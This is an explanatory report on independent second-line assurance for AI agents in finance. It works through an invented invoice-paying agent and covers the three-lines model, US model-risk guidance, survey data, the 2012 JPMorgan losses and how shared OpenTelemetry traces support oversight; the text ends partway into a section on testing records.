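# Independent second-line assurance for high-impact AI agents

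## What a second line is and why AI agents raise the question

In a large organisation, the people who do a piece of work are rarely the only ones who check it. At a bank, for example, lenders grant loans, a separate risk department sets limits on the lending and questions the lenders' judgement, and auditors examine both. Risk managers call the risk department a *second line*, meaning a function that sets standards for the people who run an activity, monitors them and challenges them, but does not run the activity itself.

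Organisations now have to decide whether to build a second line for AI agents. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, payment systems or code. A second line for agents reads the same records as the team that runs them, reaches its own judgement of how they behave and, in some versions, can restrict them or switch them off. The difficult part is deciding how far the power to intervene should extend, because someone else, usually a senior executive, is already accountable for what the agent does.

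### From advice to action

When a language model only summarises a contract or drafts a reply, a person reads the result, has a chance to notice errors and decides what to do next. Once a developer gives the same model tools and permission to use them, it may act without anyone reading its output first. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives the examples of an agent that prepares an application, updates a customer record or initiates a payment. Mills also observes that people now apply the word "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. He describes a genuine agent as one that decides for itself how to approach the task, which tools to use and when to ask a person for input.

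That freedom makes an agent harder to check than a fixed workflow, whose developers can list the steps in advance and test each one. An agent's steps vary from run to run, and an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong supplier record, becomes an input to every later step.

AI agents are also working unattended for longer. Mills cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading models finish about half the time. By February 2026, these were tasks that would take a person 12 hours. A success rate of one half would be useless for paying bills, so a finance department can learn little from this figure about reliability on routine work. But the trend suggests that it is becoming less safe to assume a person will step in before much happens.

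A *high-impact agent* is one whose mistakes could seriously harm people, finances, rights or critical services. Mills considers how much value an action carries, whether it can be reversed, and whether it is material to the customer's outcome. He expects firms to automate more where tasks are routine and easy to undo, and to keep stronger controls elsewhere. On this view, impact depends more on the agent's task and permissions than on its model. For example, the same model might take meeting notes in one department and refuse insurance claims in another.

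### An agent that pays invoices

Mills's features describe one action at a time, and an invented example shows what that can miss. A company uses an agent to process about 40,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging about £900 each, or about £36 million in total. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order and delivery record, compares the bank details with the company's file and instructs the payment. A manager in accounts payable has to approve payments above £10,000, and the agent makes the rest alone.

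The invoices total £36 million a month, so fewer than 3,600 of them, or 9%, can be above the £10,000 limit and go to a manager. More than 36,400 payments therefore go out every month without anyone looking at them first. The company has a decent reason for this, since checking all 40,000 invoices at two minutes each would take some 1,330 hours, the work of eight or nine full-time clerks.

The company treats the agent as high-impact because of the combined value of its payments, although no single £900 payment is high-impact. A fault that sends 1% of average-sized payments astray costs the company £360,000 a month, less whatever it recovers. An honest supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, but a fraudster who has put his own account number on a supplier's invoice will not return the money.

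Mills describes autonomy by what the person still has to do, using a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues. The last column below shows each level applied to invoices.

| Level | The person's role | What the system does | With invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Supports on demand | Extracts the amount and due date from an invoice that a clerk has opened |
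| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Works through a mismatch between invoice and order with the clerk |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, while the person gives guidance | Draws up the month's payments and asks which suppliers come first |
| 4 | Approver | Acts, while the person signs off key steps | Prepares a £14,000 payment for a manager to approve |
| 5 | Observer | Executes, while the person monitors | Pays £900 and logs it for later review |

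The invoice agent operates at level 4 for payments above £10,000 and at level 5 for those below. A level therefore applies to a kind of action, and a company can move thousands of payments from one level to the next by changing that threshold, without changing the model. Mills does not predict that everything will drift to level 5, but he places the deeper problems of consent, accountability, audit and redress there, because the person no longer makes each decision and only sets the boundaries and looks at outcomes afterwards.

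The table uses Mills's term "operator" for the person using the tool, but in the oversight of agents, the *operator* is the team that builds, configures and runs the agent day to day, whatever its level of autonomy.

### Who owns, who challenges, who audits

The term "lines" comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body. CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance* traces it to a 2013 position paper, *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control*, in which the lines were operational management, the risk management and compliance functions, and internal audit. In July 2020 the institute revised the scheme and dropped "defense" from the name, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020).

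In the revised model, the first line delivers products and services and manages the risk that comes with them. The second line provides expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk. The third line, internal audit, gives independent assurance on how well the other two are doing. A governing body, normally the board, oversees all three lines, delegates authority to management and receives reports from each line.

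Under the IIA's model, the first line remains responsible for managing risk however strong the second line is, so a company cannot transfer that responsibility to the people who check it. The lines are roles and need not be separate departments. One team, or even one person, can hold both first-line and second-line roles. Read literally, this would let the engineer who configures the invoice agent also be the person who challenges it, which would be a weak safeguard for £36 million a month. The model does not require a separate second line, so a company that wants one has to choose to set it up.

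At the invented company, the operators are the payments automation team, who built the agent and run it. The *risk owner*, the named person accountable for the risk the agent creates, is the chief financial officer, whose department uses it. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA looks for the same two roles, expecting a firm to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable. The second line is a small agent assurance team under the chief risk officer. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board.

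Before launch, the agent receives a *risk classification*, a tier that determines which controls it must have. Suppose the top tier requires a daily comparison of supplier bank details with an outside register, and the operators have not finished building that check. They can ask for an *exception*, a recorded and time-limited permission to run the agent without that control. Some risk will remain even when every control works, and the chief financial officer signs a *risk acceptance* agreeing to bear it.

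Once the agent is live, each run leaves a *trace*, the time-ordered record of its inputs, model calls, tool calls, approvals and results. An *evaluator* judges a trace against a stated criterion, such as whether the account paid matches the account on file. An evaluator can be a rule, a statistical test, another AI model or a person. If the assurance team finds a problem, there are two remedies short of scrapping the agent. *Narrowing* reduces what the agent may do alone, for example by cutting its limit from £10,000 to £1,000. *Suspension* stops it from acting until someone with authority restores it. If the chief financial officer disagrees, an *escalation right* lets the assurance team take the dispute to a higher authority, which must respond.

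The company wants this team to provide *effective challenge*, a term from US banking guidance on models for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get things changed. The IIA's list of second-line tasks includes monitoring and challenge but no power to stop anything. If the assurance team can suspend the agent, the company added that power itself, knowing that a suspension could delay payments to suppliers and that the chief financial officer would have to explain the delays.

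### Approvers, monitors, auditors and outside evaluators

Several other people and systems check the invoice agent, and companies sometimes point to one of them as their second line.

The most likely candidate for a second line is the manager who approves payments above £10,000, but she is a step in the process. She decides whether a particular £14,000 payment should go out, while the assurance team asks whether £10,000 is the right limit and whether her approval catches any problems. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on what the model produced. The manager is badly placed to notice this about herself, but someone reading a few months of traces would easily see if she had approved every payment, most of them within seconds.

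The operators' own automated monitoring is harder to tell apart from a second line, because it may use the same data and similar tests. The payments automation team has alerts for duplicate invoices and sudden jumps in spending, which are valuable and work faster than any outside reviewer. But the operators chose the thresholds and can mute the alerts. Honest mistakes are a bigger worry than bad faith. If the team wrongly believes that a new suffix on an invoice number always means a new invoice, it will build that belief into both the agent and the duplicate alert, and both will pass the same double payment. Adding a second agent to check the first does not solve this problem if the same team wrote the instructions for both.

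Internal audit is independent in a way the assurance team cannot be. The IIA bases that independence on accountability to the governing body, unfettered access to people and records, and freedom from interference. It also requires auditors to stay out of management's decisions and not to give assurance on work they were recently responsible for. An audit department that suspended the invoice agent in March could not credibly audit the suspension in June, and under the IIA's model the board would have to bring in a qualified third party. That is a strong reason to give the second line any power to stop agents. But the second line remains part of management and, in the IIA's words, is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines. Internal audit also works at a different pace, and follows a plan that the board approves, while the agent makes about 1,900 payments every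 working day.

In the IIA's model, outside evaluators are "external assurance providers". Organisations use them to satisfy laws and regulators, or to supplement their own checks. A testing firm might know far more about attacks on language models than anyone at the company. But its staff typically see only what the company shows them, for the length of a contract, and can recommend changes but not order them. The assurance team can use their findings as evidence, but it still has to check any changes the operators make to the agent after the testers have left.

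### How common agents are, and who watches them

The most detailed recent figures on agents in UK finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. It drew responses from 196 firms, among them banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of those completed the full version with the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for the 105. Some 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind:

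| Kind of agent in use | Share of the 105 | Roughly how many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 84 |
| Executes actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The invoice agent, with its approval step above £10,000, fits the third row. Its job is rarer still, as no more than 9% of these firms used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes.

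The 80% covers only firms that answered the full version of the survey, though summaries sometimes attach it to all respondents. If none of the 91 firms that skipped the full version had an agent, the share among all 196 would be about 43%, and if all of them did, it would be a little under 90%. Firms that answer a long questionnaire about AI may well be the ones that use more of it. Comparisons over time are less reliable still. The regulators reported that 86% of respondents used AI of some kind, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but they cautioned that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the participating firms and not the whole sector. There is almost no baseline for agents, since Mills found them effectively absent from related surveys two years earlier.

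Large financial firms in Hong Kong are also adopting AI agents. The city's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 30% already used agentic AI and 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. The commission wants controls to match an application's permissions and potential impact, and does not insist that a person approve every action.

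The UK survey responses show much more governance structure than continuous checking. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards and 84% had central governance or model-risk forums. Human approval and review before deployment were widespread. According to DIGIT, only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring after deployment, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. Continued checks matter because an agent that passed its review in January may be running on a new model, with new tools and a higher limit, by June.

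Bought-in systems are a particular gap in assurance. Legal 500 reports that third-party systems made up 53% of those that firms rated highly material, and that 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for these. A vendor can vouch for its product in general but cannot know whether £10,000 is a sensible limit for a particular customer.

None of these figures measures how many firms have a second line that actually examines agents. A central forum might do so, or it might only review the operators' slides once a month. The closest thing to an inside account is the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which records three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants described second-line risk functions as cautious enough about AI that they might be delaying deployments, and disagreed about whether that much caution was right. They attributed it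 partly to a shortage of AI skills and partly to a wish to be able to prove compliance. Several also said that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs map to its outputs, would stop working as generative and agentic systems spread, and that risk managers needed to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. A second line that follows this advice has to look at what agents do after launch, which requires access to records that the operators hold.

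## What independence from the operators requires

A second line with access to every record may still be too lenient with the people it reviews. Its members may depend on those people for a bonus, a budget or their next job, or they may have helped to design the agent and be reluctant to find fault with it. Separate reporting lines address the dependence but don't stop members from reviewing an agent they helped to design.

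The most detailed public account of what independent review needs comes from US banking. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the statistical models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and measure risk. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7, bases effective challenge of a model on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Independence mostly concerns incentives, but it is of little use if everyone can ignore the reviewer.

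### Six things a company can check

The reporting line is the easiest part of independence to see. At the invoice company, the operators and the assurance team share no manager below the chief executive. The organization chart doesn't show who can remove the head of assurance, or whether finance sees draft findings before anyone else does. Someone checking the arrangement could compare the first drafts of the last three findings with the final versions.

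Independence also depends on *pay and promotion*. In the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's copy of the 2011 guidance (FDIC, 2024), the regulators suggest tying validators' pay and appraisals directly to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they are. Suppose instead that a fifth of each reviewer's bonus depends on the company's cost-saving programme, which counts the savings from replacing eight or nine clerks with the invoice agent. A reviewer who recommends suspending the agent could then reduce their own bonus. Promotion incentives are harder to police because nobody writes them down. If the last three people to leave the assurance team all took better-paid jobs in payments automation, the remaining reviewers will have noticed, and may be reluctant to criticise a team they hope to join.

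An inadequate *budget* can weaken a review even if nobody disputes its findings. Suppose the assurance team pays 5p for an AI model to judge each trace, so covering all 40,000 invoices costs £2,000 a month. If finance provides the money, it can halve the coverage and justify it as a saving. Even a protected budget can become too small. If the agent's volume doubles to 80,000 invoices, £2,000 covers only half of them. The company should therefore check who pays, who can cut the budget during the year, and whether it rises with the agent's workload.

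The team also needs to choose its own tests and thresholds, because the operators can rewrite their own tests as easily as they can mute their alerts.

The 2011 guidance makes the model's owner responsible for *access to information*, including everything that validation needs. The reviewer therefore relies on the person under review to decide what is necessary. The regulators partly recognised this problem, since they also wrote that a model's developer is an important source of information but cannot be the only one. An organisation can check access by seeing whether a reviewer can open a record without asking the operators and, if not, how long the last request took.

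The remaining requirement is that reviewers *did not build* what they are reviewing. Under the 2011 guidance, validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes. An assurance team is more likely to lose this kind of independence by giving advice than by building the system itself. If the team suggested the £10,000 approval limit during a design meeting, it will be judging its own suggestion when it later reviews whether the limit works. Second lines are supposed to give advice, so forbidding it would be a mistake, but the team can record who advised on what and give the later review to somebody else.

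The regulators asked internal audit to evaluate the objectivity, competence and standing of the main validators. They also proposed judging validators' influence by a pattern of actual cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use, because of validation, which an organisation chart cannot show. For the invoice agent, this requires a list of findings and what happened to each. An acceptance rate of 28 out of 30 findings would be misleading if the 28 concerned documentation and the two that the operators refused concerned payment limits. A year without changes is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may be timid or the agent may be good.

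### Effective challenge in 2011 and in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the term "effective challenge" but changes several of the conditions around it.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
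|---|---|---|
| Who challenges, and to what end | Objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and produce appropriate changes | Objective experts who evaluate model risk and effect appropriate changes throughout the model's life |
| What the challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to effect change |
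| Who validates | Generally people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the result | No matching rule; quality depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure |
| Power over a model's use | Control staff should have authority to restrict it | No named holder of such authority |
| Review after launch | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model's purpose and method and on how often it changes |

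The definitions are close and differ most in how they treat incentives. In 2011 the regulators explained that incentives to challenge are stronger with separation from development and with suitable pay practices and corporate culture. The 2026 guidance calls for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and gives misaligned incentives between reporting lines as an example of a conflict to manage, but its definition no longer mentions pay.

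A bank could use the 2026 text's new sentence about organisational structure to justify putting validators inside the development team. That would be a stretch, but the 2011 text already gave the reading some support. In it, the regulators wrote that independence is "not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. They also accepted that developers may be the best people to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party critically reviews the work and does additional validation itself. The 2026 text omits the default that the 2011 text set before allowing these departures.

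The lost authority matters more for agents. Under the 2011 guidance, control staff, who measured and limited the risk that business units took, "should have the authority to restrict the use of models". They were also to monitor any limits on use. They could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, subject to other controls such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use until then. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or use it only under very tight constraints until it had fixed them.

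The 2011 guidance gave a second line the power to restrict a model's use while leaving accountability elsewhere. Model owners in the business were ultimately accountable for a model's use and performance, within the framework set by bank policy. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), told senior managers to ensure that suitable steps, such as restricting its use, were taken when a model showed limitations. The guidance did not settle what should happen if an owner and the control staff disagreed about a restriction, but it did give validators explicit authority to escalate their findings.

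Under the 2026 guidance, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if, for example, it has an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned and choose controls, which may include limits on use. These precautions are sensible, but the guidance gives nobody in particular the job of refusing, and a business unit can easily call its need urgent.

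Both texts are guidance, not law. The 2026 version states that failing to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism, although supervisors may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. It is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets.

### What still applies to agents

The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect a bank's own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything outside the guidance's scope.

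The exclusion applies to only part of a typical system. If the invoice agent belonged to a large US bank, the guidance would not cover the language model that reads invoices and decides what to do. It would cover a separate statistical model that scores each payment for fraud, even if only the agent used the score. It would not cover a fixed rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts, because it also excludes deterministic rule-based software. A bank that followed the text literally could carefully validate the fraud model and apply no comparable discipline to the agent that decides whether to act on its score.

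Industry opinion was divided on whether the older principles could be extended to AI. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, had told the government in October 2025 that the 2011 guidance needed clarifying but remained an effective foundation, even as banks adopted AI. After the change, the American Banker opinion piece *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

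Since then the OCC has filled part of the gap. On 4 November 2026 it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI. The OCC bases the strength of controls on the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse, and says higher-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation", among other measures. One of the framework's sixteen components covers internal audit and independent challenge, and another extends model risk management to these systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also asks whether the people overseeing high-consequence uses have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. It warns that a single validation before launch may not be enough for systems that change with each model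 update or new prompt.

The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and that the OCC does not intend it as a compulsory self-assessment. But Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. A bank without anybody independent of the operators would struggle to answer those questions convincingly.

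In April 2026 the OCC also announced, in its bulletin *Model Risk Management*, that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk management, covering in particular banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request was still only a plan on 12 June, when CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described supervisors as gathering information and relying on existing frameworks. By mid-November there was no sign that the agencies had issued it. The FDIC has issued a separate request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

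### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in 2012

Nine months after the 2011 guidance was issued, independence at JPMorgan Chase, one of the largest US banks, existed mainly on paper. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion. One of the office's portfolios, run from London, traded credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether borrowers default or seem more likely to. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), and a task force of the bank's management published its account the same year.

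The office's risk managers formally reported to the bank's independent risk function, but this made very little difference. The office had its own risk limits, its own risk committee and, from January 2012, its own chief risk officer, who had earlier worked in the office. The bank's task force found that the committee met infrequently and that all its regular attendees came from inside the office. It also found that some of the risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough of the business and did not feel able to ask hard questions or take their concerns to the bank's central risk function.

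The bank did not lack information either. Between January and April 2012 the office breached its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times, according to the Senate subcommittee, and the bank's systems recorded the breaches. In the first three months of the year, the traders roughly tripled the portfolio's net size, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The subcommittee reported that managers questioned the measures, raised the limits or let the breaches continue. One calculation, the comprehensive risk measure, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year, very close to its eventual loss. The office's senior market risk officer, who was meant to question its risk-taking, dismissed the numbers as garbage.

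The most relevant episode for the choice of tools concerns *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January the office exceeded both its own limit of $95 million and, for several days, the limit for the whole bank. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new value-at-risk model that its own staff had developed. Its reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach even though the positions had not shrunk.

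An independent group within the bank had reviewed and approved the new model, so the formal control operated. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the business had hurried the review and may have made the reviewers readier to overlook operational flaws. The model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to divide by their average, an error that probably cut estimated volatility by about half in that part of the calculation. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

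Operators should still be able to improve a measure, because measures do need replacing. The staff who complained that the old model was too conservative may have believed it. The trouble was the timing and the effect on the limit. If a new measure halves every reading, an unchanged limit of $95 million allows as much risk as a $190 million limit did under the old measure. The 2011 guidance already contained a remedy called parallel outcomes analysis, which tests the original and adjusted models side by side against actual results. Suppose the invoice agent's operators are over their limit for duplicate payments and propose a better way of counting them. The assurance team can run both counts for a couple of months and keep applying the old limit to the old count until the comparison is finished.

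The case is limited as evidence. Traders also misreported the value of their positions, which honest operators would not do, and the bank's task force described the risk team as thin and in places underqualified. More independence without better staff might have produced a risk manager who objected but could not explain why.

### Strong risk functions and bank losses

One disaster cannot show whether strong risk functions generally help. Two studies of the financial crisis provide better evidence, and both use public documents to measure independence.

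In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built a risk management index for about seventy large, listed US bank holding companies, the parent firms that own banks. The index combined facts such as whether a firm had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They compared the index with each firm's *tail risk*, roughly the average loss on its shares over the worst days of a year.

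Firms with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk during the crisis, fewer loans in or near default, and better operating results and share returns. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and higher return on assets the next year, with other firm characteristics held equal. Comparing firms over time can separate a change in a firm's risk function from its fixed traits. It cannot rule out that a new chief executive both promoted the chief risk officer and sold the riskiest loans, in which case the sales might explain most of the result.

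The index also measures rank, pay and committee activity across an entire firm. Those are reasonable stand-ins for influence, but a reader could learn little from them about a single office such as the one in London, where risk managers did not feel free to object. They also do not show whether anyone in the risk function understood the models.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared US banks' share returns and return on equity during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors, rather than to the chief executive, did significantly better, which in that period mostly meant losing less. Standard measures of good governance, such as the independence of the board, were mostly unrelated to performance, or even negatively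 related to it.

This is some evidence that structure is more than a formality. But a board that wants to hear directly from its chief risk officer may be cautious in other ways, and the study compares banks during one unusual crisis. Share returns reflect investors' fears as well as banks' losses. Neither study examined reviewers of software or AI agents. Loan reviewers can have weeks before a loan goes bad, but the invoice agent pays thousands of bills in that time.

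Together with the JPMorgan case, the two studies suggest that a direct line to the top and a well-paid, senior head of risk are associated with better outcomes on average, but that a firm can have most of the formal apparatus and still fail. For the invoice company, this means considering the chief risk officer's independence as well as the assurance team's. If she depends on the chief executive's goodwill and has no independent access to the board, the team's separation from finance protects it only until the dispute reaches the chief executive.

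### When distance costs competence

People who run agents fairly complain that independent reviewers often do not know enough about the work, and separation makes this worse. A reviewer who has never handled invoices may not know that one supplier adds a letter to the number when it reissues an invoice, and may report 400 suspected duplicates of which 12 are real. After the second such report, finance stops reading them, and the reviewer loses influence despite still being independent.

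Under the 2011 guidance, validators should have technical expertise and significant familiarity with the line of business that uses the model, but no stake in the result. In a small field, it is hard to find people who meet all these conditions, because people usually become familiar with a business by working in it. The shortage of AI skills that banks and insurers described to the Bank of England makes them even harder to find. A reviewer without this knowledge may be too cautious, or may approve something they don't understand because the operators sound confident.

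One way to give the assurance team operational knowledge is to rotate engineers into it. An engineer who moves from payments automation for two years knows how the agent really behaves, including the undocumented shortcuts, but she would be reviewing her own work. The company can prevent this by barring her from reviewing the invoice agent for her first year, although that removes the best-informed member of a small team from the review she understands best. She can still answer her colleagues' questions. Her return to payments automation is a harder problem. A reviewer who expects to go back in eighteen months has a reason to be agreeable now, and the company can weaken that reason only by having the chief risk officer write her appraisals and by giving her another role to move to.

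Another approach is to embed a reviewer among the operators while she reports elsewhere. She sits with them, attends design meetings and hears about problems before they become incidents, but the chief risk officer sets her pay and only he can remove her. JPMorgan had something close to this on paper, so a separate reporting line alone does not protect her judgement from the influence of the people she works beside. It would help to have a colleague who sits elsewhere sign off each finding, and to end the posting after a fixed term of perhaps two years, before her loyalty shifts. A steady decline in her objections while the agent's powers grow is worth investigating.

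A cheaper option is for operators to do more of the testing themselves, which the 2011 guidance allows. For example, the payments automation team might run 500 test invoices before each release. The assurance team would repeat 50 of them to see whether it gets the same results, then write 50 new ones aimed at whatever the operators seem to have overlooked. Because the first 500 draw on the operators' knowledge, the second line needs only enough skill to recognise what is missing, though that is still a good deal. Hiring an outside firm does not remove this need, since the regulators expected someone inside the bank to be able to understand and evaluate the firm's results. They also warned that outsiders need time to learn a bank's data and systems.

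These replies assume that some parts of independence can be relaxed more safely than others. Reviewers and operators can probably sit together, share test results and talk every day with little loss of independence, and doing so gives reviewers most of the competence they lack. Independence matters more for pay, removal and the right to keep the old measure running, because the business can use these to put pressure on a reviewer who is right. This ranking is a judgement based largely on one bank's failure, and other cases might change it.

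In some companies, the only two people who understand the agent will be the two who built it, and changing the reporting lines will not provide a third. The 2011 guidance covered a similar problem at banks. A bank that could not carry out the necessary validation before using a model should document this, tell the model's users and senior managers, and compensate for the uncertainty with other controls. For the invoice company, that could mean sending every payment above £1,000 to a manager until it has hired someone who can judge whether £10,000 is a safe threshold.

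## Reading the same traces as the operators

To judge whether £10,000 is a safe threshold, a reviewer has to see what the agent does with real invoices. The operators' existing traces are the obvious evidence. The assurance team will usually do better to read these traces, and test them before relying on them, than to build its own recorder.

### One invoice, field by field

Suppose a packaging supplier sends the company an invoice for £14,000. The agent looks up the supplier, finds the purchase order, compares the bank details with those the company has on file for the supplier, asks a manager to approve the payment and then sends it. The software around the agent records each operation as a *span*, which has a name, a start and end time, a status and a set of labelled fields. The trace is all the spans from one run, in order.

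OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software keeps of its own activity, publishes standard names for these fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agent runs, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the tools agents use. The table applies the April 2026 versions to the £14,000 invoice.

| Operation | Fields that OpenTelemetry requires or recommends | Content that the operators must switch on |
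|---|---|---|
| Whole run (`invoke_agent`) | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model requested and model that answered; amount of text read and written; why the model stopped | Instructions, messages to and from the model, list of available tools |
| Look up the supplier (`retrieval`) | Data source, any error | Search text, documents found |
| Find the purchase order (`execute_tool`) | Tool's name and type, identifier of the call, any error | Order number sent, order returned |
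| Compare bank details (`execute_tool`) | The same | Both account numbers, result of the comparison |
| Manager's approval | None | Whatever the company adds |
| Send the payment (`execute_tool`) | Tool's name and type, identifier of the call, any error | Amount, account, bank's reference |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a reviewer can see that the agent called the payment tool at 09:16 and that the call succeeded. She can't see how much it paid or to whom, so she can't even check whether the account paid matches the one on file. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it is often bulky and sensitive, and because operational data and user data may need different access rules. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store, with only a reference in the trace. This would suit the invoice company, which could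 give the assurance team access to the content store without opening it to every engineer who debugs the agent.

Standard traces have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, so a reviewer can find the date when a vendor started using a newer model under the same product name, even if nobody announced the change.

The missing approval field is more awkward because the company's main control on large payments is a person's approval. The operators have to add their own fields, and it's worth asking them to record more than a name and a "yes". If the trace includes what the manager saw, when she opened the request and when she approved it, the assurance team can find approvals given too quickly for a proper review, such as four seconds after the request was opened.

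The standard names are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. Greptime (2026) lists changes in each earlier version, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. If an evaluator still searches for the old name after an upgrade, it will find nothing, and a reviewer might mistake the empty result for a month without problems.

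### Why share the records

When both teams read the same trace, they can discuss whether the agent acted well without first having to establish what it did. Suppose the assurance team objects that the agent paid a supplier whose name on the invoice differed slightly from the name on file. Both teams can see the two names, the amount and the time, so they only need to decide whether the agent should have asked a clerk. If each team had its own recorder and the recordings differed, they might spend a week working out which one was faulty, and the chief financial officer would find it hard to tell a technical fault from a real disagreement.

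A second recorder also takes a lot of engineering time. The easiest place for one is the gateway, the server through which a company routes its calls to AI models. But as Wang points out, a gateway misses any planning, retrieval or tool use that doesn't pass through it. To capture the rest, the assurance team would have to put its own code inside the agent, which would make the team partly responsible for the system it reviews.

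The drawback is that the assurance team inherits every fault in the operators' records, including gaps. Engineers often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to monitor speed and cost. If the operators keep one trace in ten and an agent misdirects 20 payments in a month, there is a 12% chance that none of them appear in the sample.

Other faults come from filtering. OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten messages and lets a company edit their content before storing it, so the trace should contain the edited version. An operator may mask all but the last four digits of each account number to protect suppliers' privacy, but a reviewer then can't confirm that two accounts are the same. It is better to store a keyed hash, a code computed from the account number and a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so the reviewer can compare accounts without seeing the numbers.

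Plain errors are the hardest to notice. If a bug makes the comparison tool check the invoice's account number against itself, every trace will contain the result "match", the operators' alerts won't fire, and an assurance evaluator that reads the result field will also find nothing wrong. Reading more traces won't help, because they all contain the same mistake. To catch it, the assurance team has to compare the traces with records that someone else keeps for their own purposes.

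### Testing the record

The assurance team can test a set of traces for completeness, integrity, timeliness, context and custody. None of these tests takes much AI expertise, and an accountant would find several of them familiar.

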